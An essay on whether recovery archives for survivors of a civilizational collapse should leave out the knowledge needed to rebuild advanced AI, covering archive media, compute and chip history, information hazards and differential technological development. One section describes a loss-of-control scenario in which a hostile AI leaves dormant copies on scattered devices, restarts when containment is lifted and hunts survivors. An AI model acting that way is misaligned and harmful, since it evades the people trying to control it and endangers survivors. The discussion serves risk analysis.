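# Whether recovery archives should withhold the knowledge needed to rebuild advanced AI

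## What recovery archives are and what their makers must decide

A recovery archive is a store of knowledge meant to help survivors rebuild after a collapse of civilization. It may be kept on paper, film, disk or another medium. The idea is popular enough that the group behind the Long Now Foundation's *Manual for Civilization* keeps a running list of such projects. The group has received proposals for books, stone tablets, an etched metal disk and a constantly updated wiki. When the makers of these archives name a cause of collapse, it is usually an asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear war.

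Advanced AI here means AI systems capable enough that losing control of them could cause a global catastrophe. If such a system caused the collapse, survivors who learned from an archive how to build computers and train AI could repeat the disaster. But leaving that knowledge out might slow their recovery or stop it partway.

### Forms of archive

The simplest recovery archive is a single book, such as *The Knowledge* by Lewis Dartnell, a British professor of science communication. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said that its 300 pages hold only a small fraction of what survivors would need. The book covers all of mathematics in a footnote. A fuller version would be what he calls a "total book", with copies in repositories around the world and conspicuous markers to lead people to them. *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals*, a funding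 proposal from the effective altruism community (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), suggests keeping copies in places such as nuclear bunkers and submarines.

Other makers seal a collection for the future. The Crypt of Civilization, an airtight chamber at Oglethorpe University in Atlanta, is due to open in 8113. These chambers are closer to time capsules than to manuals, since they contain a record of a civilization but not instructions for rebuilding it.

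Digital archives hold far more. *Civilization Recovery Kits*, another proposal from the same community, would place boxes in libraries, museums and stations, each with a hand-cranked generator and a laptop full of reference works and software. But *Resilient ways to archive valuable technical / cultural / ecological information*, also a funding proposal, points out that nobody designs CDs or flash memory to survive for centuries. Even if a disk lasts, its finders have to work out how to read it. The website Centauri Dreams reports a suggestion by the Long Now Foundation that the makers of one durable disk etch a tiny instruction manual to go with it.

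In 2018, Kelvin Long, a researcher on interstellar flight, proposed a carved stone object 6 to 12 inches across, perhaps with twelve faces, that would last more than 100,000 years. He also proposed spreading about 1,000 copies over all the continents and having experts reduce each field to a dozen or so founding principles.

An archive's medium partly determines what it includes about AI. A stone the size of a football has no room for machine learning, so its makers don't have to decide whether to include it. A copy of Wikipedia includes its articles on neural networks unless someone removes them.

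### Knowledge in a usable order

Most towns have a library that would survive a pandemic, but Dartnell wants an archive arranged differently, because a library book may explain how people do a thing now, with an industrial economy to supply the tools and materials. He compares development to a ladder and argues that nobody can jump from level zero to level 100 in one step, so survivors need each rung explained in terms of the rungs below it. He gives the example of generating electricity from sunlight. A solar panel looks simple and needs little upkeep, but its silicon must be extremely pure, and only a society that already has plenty of energy can purify it. An archive for people near the bottom of the ladder would therefore start with mirrors, which are easy to make and can concentrate enough sunlight to drive a steam turbine.

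Where readers should start in an archive depends on how severe the collapse was. *How long until recovery after collapse*, part of an ongoing literature review on societal collapse, divides recovery into three transitions: from hunting and gathering to early farming or herding, then to a pre-industrial society, and then to an industrial one. *Civilization Recovery Kits* plans for an extreme case in which only 10,000 to 100,000 people survive. One reply to it suggests that for so few people, knowledge of technology from after 1950 could be mostly useless for many generations, except as a guide to scavenged equipment. After a milder collapse, some of the people rebuilding chip factories might have worked in them before.

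It is unclear how much documents can help survivors rebuild, even when they are in the right order. The Long Now Foundation observes that people living after the fall of Rome had Roman engineering all around them, and that an aqueduct is worthless without a society to maintain it. *Research the technology required to restart modern civilization* warns that restarting from Wikipedia could be very slow, and suggests placing equipment and training in relatively safe places such as New Zealand. Part of the difficulty is that documents do not fully convey tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice. This doubt applies equally to an archive's dangers and its benefits, because withholding instructions for making advanced chips would do little to slow survivors if the instructions would barely have helped them.

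An editor can delete a subject from an unordered collection of articles and leave most of the others about as useful as before, but deleting one from an archive that arranges knowledge in steps can do more damage, because later steps may depend on it.

### Recovery after an AI catastrophe

Partial recovery is the case in which an AI catastrophe destroys much of civilization but leaves people able to rebuild. Many imagined AI catastrophes would not leave them able to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three irreversible outcomes: extinction; a collapse after which people may survive but can never restore a viable civilization; and disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses its influence over its own future, possibly while living in comfort. A catastrophe avoids all three if people survive, enough of civilization remains or can return,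 and humans keep or can regain meaningful influence over their future. By this account, a society could count as recovered without reproducing today's technologies or ever building advanced AI.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a related distinction between scenarios in which regaining control is impossible and those in which it is extremely costly. An archive would be of little use in the impossible scenarios, because people living under a system they cannot remove are not free to rebuild. In the costly ones, both the incident and the measures people take to stop it cause damage. His middle tier of responses to a hostile system includes shutting down networks and denying it computing infrastructure. The most severe tier involves shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Survivors might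 therefore be left with a power grid that their own governments had deliberately switched off or wrecked.

Much of the physical aftermath of an AI catastrophe could still resemble that of other disasters. Dartnell notes that a nuclear war might leave large areas of radioactive wasteland, while a biological disaster could kill people and leave their belongings behind. Long assumes a disaster worse than either, which destroys all infrastructure, libraries and electronic memory and leaves a few thousand survivors at most. An AI catastrophe would probably leave more machines than Long assumes, although if it involved a nuclear war, it would leave the same kind of ruins as any other nuclear war.

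The main difference after an AI catastrophe is that some of the remaining machines might be dangerous. Gruetzemacher says an AI system may survive in a contained state, and he wants responders to eliminate the threat before they relax containment. A hostile system could have left dormant copies on scattered devices and could restart once restrictions are lifted. Reconnecting computers is an ordinary part of recovery, but it could restart the disaster without any new AI research, whereas repairing a power grid after a pandemic would not revive the virus. A hostile system might also search for survivors or their archives. Zhang (2022) describes a project to build refuges for people and essential resources, and presents the refuges as a defence against "non-agentic threats", which excludes an enemy able to plan.

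Survivors of a loss of control would also know, at least at first, what AI had done, and they might refuse to rebuild it whatever their archive contained. But Long expects survivors' grandchildren to have no direct memory of the old world, and sees a risk that everything is lost by the third or fourth generation unless someone writes it down. If rebuilding a computer industry took longer than that, the people deciding whether to build AI would depend on what their ancestors had recorded about it.

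Some of these catastrophes could happen without a hostile machine. In one of the accidental cases Gruetzemacher lists, people depend on AI for so long that they lose survival skills or control over infrastructure. They would need a recovery archive more than most, because they would have lost the skills before the collapse began.

### Machine learning, compute and chips

Machine learning is the method behind nearly all present-day AI. In ordinary programming, people write out the steps a computer follows. In machine learning, they write a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a procedure that adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A language model starts with random parameters and ends up able to predict the next piece of a text. The core procedure can fit in a textbook chapter.

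A training run is one complete execution of that procedure. The computer takes a batch of examples, measures the error in the model's outputs, calculates which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats with the next batch. For the largest models, this takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on far less hardware than it took to train. A survivor who found an intact copy could skip the training run.

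Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running an AI system takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For language models, a common rule of thumb puts the training compute at

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of word fragments in the training text).

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, floating-point operations (FLOP). A person doing one operation a second would need about 190 quadrillion years to finish.

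A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon with electronic switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them built onto it. The most advanced chips have tens of billions of transistors or more, and a chip built for AI can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, the training run above would take one chip about 190 years, or 10,000 chips a week. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Someone with the textbook but no advanced chips could train only small models, nothing close to a modern one. Dartnell describes the silicon in solar panels and in chips as products of essentially the same technology, though solar cells tolerate more impurity.

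AI therefore rests on several bodies of knowledge, or layers, and it helps to name five:

- mathematics and physics, including calculus, probability and electromagnetism
- basic electronics, such as circuits, radio and simple transistors
- computing, which takes in programming and the design of computers, slow ones included
- advanced chip-making, the purifying, printing and etching that yield fast chips in quantity
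- machine learning, with its training procedures, model designs and published results

The upper layers depend only loosely on the lower ones. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple learning machine, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, decades before anyone could make an advanced chip, but he lacked the computing power to take it further.

### The choice

Someone compiling an archive can include everything, deliberately leave out one or more of the layers (omission), or include the knowledge with safeguards. For example, they can put warnings and safety research beside it, or arrange the archive so that readers reach some parts only later or after meeting set conditions. They have to choose without knowing what kind of collapse will come, so an archive that leaves out computing because of concerns about AI will also lack it after an asteroid strike.

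Almost nobody has written about this decision directly. Dartnell considered leaving gunpowder out of his book and decided against it. A reply to *Resilient ways to archive valuable technical / cultural / ecological information* comes closer. Its writer fears that preserving a fair sample of today's knowledge could lead the next civilization into the same catastrophe, and adds that no existing project seems to take this into account. The reply gives uranium reactors and literature that glorifies war as examples, but doesn't mention AI. Gruetzemacher finds very little work even on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, a problem that comes before the question of what to teach survivors.

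Formal models of collapse have the same gap. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In each, technology grows by a fixed amount a year until resources run out or a random hazard strikes. A collapse then cuts technology to a fraction of its former level, and society lies dormant for 20 to 100 years before growing again. In the baseline settings of the futures where collapse is possible, that fraction ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. These values are assumptions chosen to fit each scenario, with no empirical data behind them. A good archive would presumably raise the fraction and shorten the dormant period. But the yearly chance of a hazard, a category that includes AI misalignment, stays constant within each future, so in the model, knowledge that speeds up rebuilding can never make the next such hazard more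 likely.

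## The case for leaving AI out, and the objections of principle

An archive good enough to speed up rebuilding could also make the next disaster more likely. The argument for omission starts from this possibility, which those simulations leave out. Its plainest statement is a comment on *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022), a thread inviting the public to suggest projects to the Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's philanthropic fund for improving humanity's long-term prospects. Replying to a proposal titled *Resilient ways to archive valuable technical / cultural / ecological information*, the commenter worries about uranium reactors and literature glorifying war.

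### The argument

With each step written out, the argument runs:

1. Human-made catastrophes are (arguably) much likelier than natural ones to make civilization collapse.
2. Technology makes the human-made ones possible.
3. An archive that preserves a faithful sample of today's knowledge, or the knowledge we think most important, may therefore steer survivors towards the same kind of catastrophe.
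4. So archivists should select what they pass on with this danger in mind.

The writer adds that very durable information might lead every later civilization into the same catastrophe, not just the next one. The choice therefore matters more for someone carving an object to last 100,000 years than for someone loading an archive onto a laptop.

Several of the writer's examples swap a technology for a safer one that does the same job. The archive would describe thorium reactors instead of uranium ones, and proof of stake instead of Bitcoin's method of securing a cryptocurrency, which uses far more electricity. Even these swaps are harder than they look. A thorium reactor, for example, normally needs uranium or plutonium to start, and it then produces uranium-233, which can be used in a bomb. It isn't clear what could substitute for AI. Conventional software does some of the same work, but it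 runs on the same computers.

This argument needs three more claims to justify leaving out AI, and the comment defends none of them: that the omission would keep survivors from building advanced AI for some time, that the delay would leave them better off, and that this benefit would outweigh whatever they lost through the omission.

### A message to 1700

*Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview published for 80,000 Hours, gives a fuller version of the same idea. Christiano was then working at OpenAI on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. He imagines that humanity dies out and that another intelligent species, perhaps descended from lizards, evolves over hundreds of millions of years, and he asks what we should leave for them to read.

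In the interview, Christiano and the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, discuss an easier case, in which people today could send as much text as they liked to readers in 1600 or 1700. Wiblin thinks they could make history go better. He would send important philosophy and discoveries in social science, but withhold the recipe for nuclear weapons. Instead, he would send what we know about sustaining international cooperation and the game theory of mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter each other because an attack would destroy both sides. Christiano adds that the senders could choose the technologies they consider good on balance.

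Wiblin expects his readers to develop nuclear weapons eventually, and wants them to be better at cooperating when they do. Christiano would tell the readers that AI alignment is a problem they probably aren't thinking about yet. The thought experiment therefore supports withholding engineering details, but gives little support to an archive that never mentions AI.

It also shows how hard it is to separate harmless knowledge from dangerous knowledge. Wiblin suggests, half joking, that the senders could include solar panels. But panels and chips share much of their silicon technology, so readers who learned to make panels would also learn part of what they need to build AI.

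Christiano is unsure how much good a message would do. In *Sending a message to the future* (2018), he roughly estimated that spending about $10 million would reduce the badness of extinction events by about 1/300, excluding those caused by AI. In the interview he says $100 million is a more realistic price, which makes the project look less cost-effective. He presumably excludes AI because a system that had replaced humanity might still exist when another intelligent species evolved.

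The case applies only partly to recovery archives. A new species would have almost no other source of information about us, so it would be unlikely to find elsewhere what the message left out. Human survivors would have other books, and some would remember how computers worked. Readers in 1700 also had governments, universities and printing presses, and survivors might have none of these.

### Would survivors repeat the catastrophe?

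The historical record supports the claim that human-made catastrophes are likelier than natural ones much better for extinction than for collapse. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping them out each century, the chance of surviving this long would be

0.99³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about one in 12 trillion. The true risk is almost certainly much lower than 1%. Farming societies, however, have existed for only about 100 centuries. If the chance of a natural disaster ending civilization everywhere were 1% a century, they would still have had a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of lasting until now. The record can't rule out a risk of that size. The premise may well be true, since nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are recent additions to the natural hazards, but archivists can't take it over from arguments about extinction.

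They also have to allow for the fact that an archive matters only after a catastrophe that leaves readers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI catastrophe is three times as likely as all other causes of collapse combined, but leaves people able to rebuild one time in ten, while the others do so nine times in ten. AI would then account for

(3 × 0.1) / (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 25%

of the collapses after which anyone uses an archive. In the other 75%, survivors could not repeat an AI catastrophe, although they could still have their first one. The case for omission doesn't strictly need AI to have caused the collapse. It needs advanced AI to be dangerous for the people rebuilding, and a collapse that AI caused would be strong evidence of that.

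Knowledge of how to build AI may not be what would lead survivors to disaster. People with that knowledge can still build AI carefully, and competition is a large part of why they might not. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. If Bostrom is right, the danger comes from capability and weak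 governance together, and removing a chapter on machine learning from an archive changes only capability.

The cheaper a technology is to use, the more of its danger lies in the knowledge itself. Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Knowing the method would be enough for disaster there, because somebody would eventually use it. In reality, the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, and the United States paid for it during a world war. Training the largest AI models is closer to the Manhattan Project. It takes thousands of advanced chips, so only large organisations can do it, and fear of a rival gives them a strong reason to hurry. An agreement between rival societies might then do more for safety than withholding the knowledge. Running a model that someone else has already trained is far cheaper, so it is closer to Bostrom's imagined world.

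Survivors would probably start with weaker governance than we have. But to make advanced chips, a society would need mines, power stations, long supply chains and some authority able to keep them working. It would therefore have a stronger government than scattered villages of survivors, though that government might still be reckless or at war with its neighbours.

The archive could affect how much survivors compete. A reply to *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals* suggests that the finders of a manual could industrialise within decades, before any other group had moved beyond stone tools. A group that far ahead would have enormous power over the others but no rival to race against. Putting copies on every continent, as Long proposes, makes the archive more likely to survive and makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it could also produce several industrial societies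 at about the same time. An archivist worried about an AI race therefore has to consider who gets the archive as well as what is in it.

Even in a society without rivals, some survivors might work on AI simply because the problem is so interesting. Nielsen quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson on the "glitter" of nuclear weapons, which Dyson found irresistible as a scientist, and admits to feeling something similar about other dangerous puzzles. To curious survivors, the omission of AI from the archive might even add to its appeal.

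### What a delay could do

The best argument for delay is that institutions take longer to develop than technology takes to copy. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that he had drafted a deadpan ten-step guide to setting up a democracy, then thrown it away because he concluded that it doesn't matter what you tell people. Whoever has the biggest gun makes the decisions, he reasoned, and societies need to develop before they are ready for democracy. Science and technology seem different to him, because people in any period need food, strong materials and basic chemistry, and can learn from a book how to get them. If he is right, people could get a complete modern technology from an archive while living under whatever government they had managed to build. Leaving out AI would give that government time to improve before people had the technology.

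This is one author's reason for cutting a chapter, and he says only that democracy is very hard to leapfrog to. Christiano is more hopeful and would include guidance on setting up institutions that don't get everyone killed, although he considers this more speculative than passing on technology. An archivist has less reason to withhold anything if documents can pass on institutions along with the technology. Otherwise, withholding is one of the few ways to keep technology from getting ahead of institutions.

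Delay doesn't produce institutions by itself, though. Rosenblatt demonstrated his perceptron in the late 1950s, but governments wrote hardly any law aimed at advanced AI until the 2020s, when powerful systems already existed. Survivors who had never heard of AI would have no reason to spend the delay preparing for it. The delay would help them mainly if their society was improving anyway, for example by building trustworthy courts or learning to keep treaties with its neighbours.

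A delay also gives people time to forget the disaster. People who had lived through an AI catastrophe might make AI very difficult to develop without ever banning it. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) suggests that opposition to nuclear power may have done this to certain nuclear technologies by making them too expensive to develop. But people need to know what they are opposing. Long estimates that unwritten knowledge could vanish by the third or fourth generation, in which case a delay of 50 years would leave some witnesses, but one of 150 years would leave only records. An archive that left out AI completely would contain no record of the disaster. A moderate delay could therefore be worse than none if it lasted long enough for people to forget the disaster but not long enough for their institutions to improve.

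Rediscovering a technology with part of the knowledge missing can also be dangerous. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American thermonuclear test that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal. The unexpected fallout killed a disputed number of people and seriously exposed more than a thousand others to radiation. The designers understood enough physics to build the bomb but not enough to predict what it would do. People who rediscovered machine learning without any account of how earlier systems had failed could be in a similar position. The comparison is loose, because nobody had hidden the missing physics from the designers of Castle Bravo, whereas an archivist who left out both AI and its failures would be creating that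 kind of ignorance on purpose.

### Gunpowder and the right to choose

Dartnell faced this kind of decision over gunpowder, which is fairly easy to describe. He considered withholding it but decided not to, reasoning that technologies are neither good nor evil and that everything depends on how people apply them. Gunpowder goes into bombs and muskets, but he also considers it indispensable for quarrying, mining and digging canals. He thinks a real recovery project should not rule out any technology, and that the new society should decide for itself which ones to adopt, as people do today with genetically engineered crops.

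His point about application fits gunpowder better than AI. A musket does harm when somebody fires it at a person, but the fear about advanced AI is that its makers could lose control of it while trying to do something useful, in which case good intentions would not be enough. His point about usefulness does apply to AI, but its strength depends on what else survivors would lose, which could be much more for some layers than for others.

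The real objection of principle is that survivors should choose for themselves. An archivist who leaves out AI to protect them comes close to paternalism, which means restricting people's choices for their own good without their consent. The archivist is also in a poor position to decide, because only the survivors will know what caused the collapse, what machines are left and how badly they need them. Survivors can't object to the omission or ask for the missing part unless someone tells them about it, and even then there may be nobody left to ask.

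Selecting for safety also turns easily into selecting for the archivist's own values, because once someone accepts that an archive should steer its readers away from catastrophe, it is tempting to steer them in other ways too. The commenter who argues for omission would include only farming that causes little suffering. Another writer, on the thread about restart manuals, playfully imagines underground cities from which effective altruists could emerge to build a utopia, with the philosopher Peter Singer on the elementary school curriculum and academic journals that require a particular kind of statistics.

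Defenders of omission can reasonably reply that paternalism concerns harm people do to themselves, whereas a group that lost control of an advanced AI system would endanger everyone else, including communities that had wanted nothing to do with it. The comparison with engineered crops is also doubtful, because a country can usually reject a crop that its neighbour grows, but nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe. And if Dartnell is right that the people with the biggest gun make the decisions, "the society itself" may not be the one choosing. Putting everything in the archive could hand the choice to whoever finds it first. Dartnell could fairly answer that the same people would control what happened without the knowledge too, and that nobody has appointed the archivist to choose in their place.

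Leaving something out of a gift is also milder than forbidding it. Dartnell's book leaves out nearly all of mathematics because he thought it would be hard to make interesting, and this wrongs nobody. Survivors whose archive lacks machine learning remain free to invent it. The objection becomes much stronger if the archivist also destroys other copies or includes false statements to mislead readers, because survivors then have fewer options than they would have had without the archive.

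The most general reply is that no option is neutral. Every archive selects what to include, and both including AI and leaving it out affect people who cannot consent. Later generations would live either with risks that the archive's first readers accepted on their behalf, or with a slower or different recovery that a stranger chose for them. It is even doubtful that distant descendants could complain of being worse off, because a different archive would have led to different marriages and different children, and most of the people alive two centuries later would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it applies whether the archivist includes AI or not.

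I think this reply defeats the strong version of the objection, that omission is wrong simply because survivors haven't agreed to it, since they haven't agreed to inclusion either. But a weaker version survives. The archivist knows so little about the survivors' situation that the default should be to leave decisions to them, and anyone who wants to override that default needs a good argument that the knowledge is unusually dangerous and that omitting it would help. Survivors could later rediscover missing knowledge but might never recover from a second AI catastrophe, which favours omission. However, deaths caused by a slow recovery are also irreversible.

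### Information hazards

Telling survivors what the archive leaves out, and why, would answer part of the charge of paternalism, because they could then at least disagree. But the notice might itself be dangerous. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, can be hazardous, but so can a general idea without details. Even drawing attention to something people could already have found out can be hazardous.

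Withholding knowledge works best when the knowledge is detailed. A process for etching advanced chips is long and exact, and someone who has only heard that it exists can do little with it. The central idea of machine learning is much shorter. A future researcher who read one sentence explaining that machines became capable when people adjusted billions of numbers to predict text would know where to look. Even if a warning that AI had destroyed the old world described no method, readers would learn from it that AI is possible and extremely powerful.

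Nielsen describes how a hint led a physicist to a bomb design. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. The physicist, Peter Zimmerman, read the interview and worked out the design himself. Nielsen suspects that something similar happened with AI, where early warnings of its dangers seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to start what became the leading AI companies. This is his impression, not the finding of a study, but if he is right, a warning left in a recovery archive could also lead some readers to pursue AI.

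Wiblin has the same doubt about a message that experts drafted to keep people away from buried nuclear waste. The message says, in part, that the place commemorates no honourable deed and that something dangerous lies below. He thinks that a future civilization would mistake the site for a religious one and become intensely curious, and that people who didn't know about radiation would be more likely to dig there than at an unmarked site.

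Taylor's case also shows that information alone is not always enough to build a weapon. A capable reader could work out the design, but the bomb also needed plutonium, which is hard to make and which governments control. Nielsen considers this lucky. Survivors would face a comparable obstacle while they lacked fast chips. A textbook on machine learning would be close to harmless then, but would become more dangerous as they recovered. Whether information is hazardous therefore depends on what its readers can already do. Nielsen makes the same point about dangerous recipes in general, which he thinks depend on accidents of a world's history as well as on the laws of physics.

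### Differential technological development

Bostrom's other relevant idea is differential technological development, which he introduced in 2002 as the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons. He doubted that anyone could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential forever, but thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in which order. Nielsen objects that an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

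This is the most reasonable form of the case for omission. Someone who arranges knowledge as a ladder, in Dartnell's sense, has unusual influence over the order in which readers learn things, and could use it to help survivors learn to govern dangerous technologies before they meet advanced AI. Wiblin wanted the same for his readers in 1700. But Bostrom's policy involves speeding up helpful technologies as well as slowing dangerous ones, and an archivist who deletes machine learning without adding anything to help survivors handle it later neglects the first part.

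To apply the policy, an archivist has to know which technologies are dangerous, and Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that has one could be tempted to strike first. Vaccines also look defensive, but an attacker could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease. Some people regard geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as protection against global warming, but Bostrom gave forms of it that individuals could carry out alone as an example of technology that should not be developed. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often think a technology's classification is obvious but disagree about what it is.

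Nielsen's most telling example is AI itself. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, among the technologies especially worth promoting. Bostrom wrote that it has its own dangers, but that humanity would have to face them at some point anyway, and that getting it early would help with other threats such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put it on such a list, and wonders how far these judgments follow whatever risk people are worried about at the time. An archivist who relied on the list in 2002 might have left out nanotechnology and made AI a priority.

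An archivist who leaves out AI today could be making the same kind of mistake in the other direction. Nielsen advises re-evaluating such judgments regularly and getting independent views from varied sources. People who maintain a digital collection can do this every few years, but the makers of a carved stone, or of a chamber due to open in 8113, can't change their decision later.

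## What AI is built from, and what recovery would lose without it

An archivist who can never revise an archive also has to consider what else each omission removes. AI shares almost all its ingredients with other technology. Some of the knowledge it depends on is also used to build bridges and radios and to run medical trials.

### Mathematics and physics

Mathematics gives AI its training procedure. To decide how to adjust a parameter, a computer calculates how much the model's error would change if that parameter changed slightly. This is a derivative, the central idea of school calculus. A model is a long series of simple functions, each taking the output of the one before, so the computer multiplies derivatives together along the series, using a rule that Leibniz had in the seventeenth century. If w is a parameter, L is the error and η is a small step size, each round of training replaces

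w with w − η × ∂L/∂w.

The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published gradient descent in 1847, with astronomical calculations in mind. The formula is the same for three parameters as for three billion. Physics contributes the theory of how electrons move through silicon, which people need to design good transistors.

Most technology more complex than a village workshop's also depends on this mathematics. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that the ancient Egyptians invented mathematics to solve problems in farming and the calendar. Survivors without calculus could still smelt iron and build mills, but they would struggle to design generators, long bridges or radio transmitters. Without probability, they would find it hard to tell whether a new medicine worked or its first patients had recovered by chance.

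Cutting only the parts AI uses most, such as methods for reducing an error step by step, would give almost no protection. Surveyors and engineers use close relatives of those methods to fit curves to measurements, and a good reader who knows calculus could quickly work the methods out again.

### Electricity, radio and silicon

Dartnell imagines a windmill that looks medieval but turns a generator. Survivors could build it with traditional carpentry and a little modern knowledge of magnets and copper wire, and they would have electricity far earlier in their development than people did the first time. With basic electronics, they could then build radios, so scattered settlements could warn each other of disease and arrange trade. They could also build X-ray machines and heart monitors.

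For AI, this layer supplies the electronic switch. The first electronic switches did not need purified silicon. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, used about 18,000 vacuum tubes, which are glass bulbs with metal parts inside. Radios of the time used similar tubes, so an archive that explains how to make a good radio also explains how to make the main component of a slow computer.

Solar power and computing both later came to rely on silicon. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and Texas Instruments began selling silicon transistors the same year. Solar cells need silicon that is at least about 99.9999% pure, and silicon for chips can contain only roughly a thousandth as much impurity. Manufacturers can use the same chemical process for both. Dartnell suspects that solar cells made from less pure silicon would not be useful, because their output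 would drop steeply as purity fell.

Leaving out silicon purification would therefore deprive survivors of solar panels and most power electronics, the devices that convert current between batteries, motors and the grid. This would be a serious setback for an industrial society, but not for a village with one windmill. Survivors could still generate electricity with Dartnell's mirrors and steam turbines. To convert current, they could use mercury-filled valves, which electrical engineers relied on for decades, although these are bulky and poisonous.

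### What simple chips do

The chip that controls a washing machine can cost less than a dollar, but that price depends on an industrial system that shoppers never see. The low price makes it easy to underestimate how much a simple chip takes to make. Dartnell warns anyone planning a restart against assuming that something is easy to make because a supermarket sells it for 99p.

Many of the most valuable uses of electronics need only very simple chips, or none:

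- Radios work with vacuum tubes or a handful of separate transistors.
- Power converters use a few large silicon devices, which have to be large because they carry heavy currents.
- The first implanted pacemaker, in 1958, had two transistors.
- Factories began using programmable controllers in the late 1960s, before anyone sold a microprocessor.
- Doctors scanned the first patient with a CT machine in 1971, using the computers of the day to turn the measurements into a picture.

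Current versions of these devices use newer chips because those are cheap and available. Many of the chips that control engines and brakes in today's cars belong to generations that were already old when the cars were built, and survivors could do most of the same jobs with even older ones.

### Computing

Computing provides the machines AI runs on and the people who can program them. The uses of computing that would most help a recovery also began on very slow machines. In 1950, a team used ENIAC to produce the first computer weather forecasts, and a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to calculate. By 1979, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was forecasting up to ten days ahead with a Cray-1, a supercomputer that could do at most about 160 million operations a second. A single modern AI chip is about six million times faster. Good forecasts would help survivors plan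 harvests and sea voyages, but forecasting would also require measurements from weather stations and balloons.

Epidemiology depends less on computers. In 1927, the Scottish researchers Kermack and McKendrick published the standard equations for how an epidemic spreads, and people can solve simple cases by hand. Health workers eradicated smallpox by the end of the 1970s, mostly with vaccines, local searches for cases and paper records. Computers help keep records for millions of people and compare many possible responses to an outbreak.

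Engineers can also do a lot without an electronic computer. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes how the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos modelled implosion, the inward blast that compresses the core of an atomic bomb. A group of women, mostly wives of the scientists, worked through the arithmetic for weeks on hand-operated calculators. Each did one kind of operation, such as adding, multiplying or cubing, and passed on the result. Survivors with mechanical calculators and clerks could design dams and aircraft this way, as engineers did in the 1930s.

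Computing becomes much harder to replace later in a recovery. A large telephone network or power grid can run without computers, though it needs far more staff, but nobody can make advanced chips without them. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on whether governments could delay dangerous technology by regulating chip factories, Gwern reports that hundreds of engineers spent five years on the Pentium 4, a home-computer processor with 42 million transistors. They designed it with specialised software, and nobody could lay out that many transistors by hand. An archive without computing would therefore also hold back advanced chip-making, even if it described every step in the factory.

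Omitting computing knowledge would do harm sooner where equipment survives. Water works, hospital machines and factory tools often contain small computers, and people who can't read or change their programs may have to scrap machines that only need new settings. So computing knowledge could be more useful in the first years after a mild collapse than in the century after a severe one.

### Old chips and advanced chips

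The obvious compromise is to include the chip-making used for radios and pacemakers and leave out the kind used for large AI models. Engineers name each generation of chip-making after the size of its smallest features in nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre, though the recent names are more labels than measurements. The speeds below are rough peak figures for different kinds of arithmetic.

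| Chip | Year | Generation | Transistors | Operations a second | What people used it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 10,000 nm | 2,300 | under 10⁵ | Desk calculators |
| Intel 486 | 1989 | 1,000 nm | 1.2 million | about 2 × 10⁷ | Office computers |
| Pentium 4 | 2000 | 180 nm | 42 million | about 6 × 10⁹ | Home computers |
| Nvidia GTX 580 | 2010 | 40 nm | 3 billion | about 10¹² | Games; two of them trained AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model, in 2012 |
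| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 21 billion | about 10¹⁴ | Training the language model GPT-3 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 5 nm class | 80 billion | about 10¹⁵ | Training many leading language models from 2023 |

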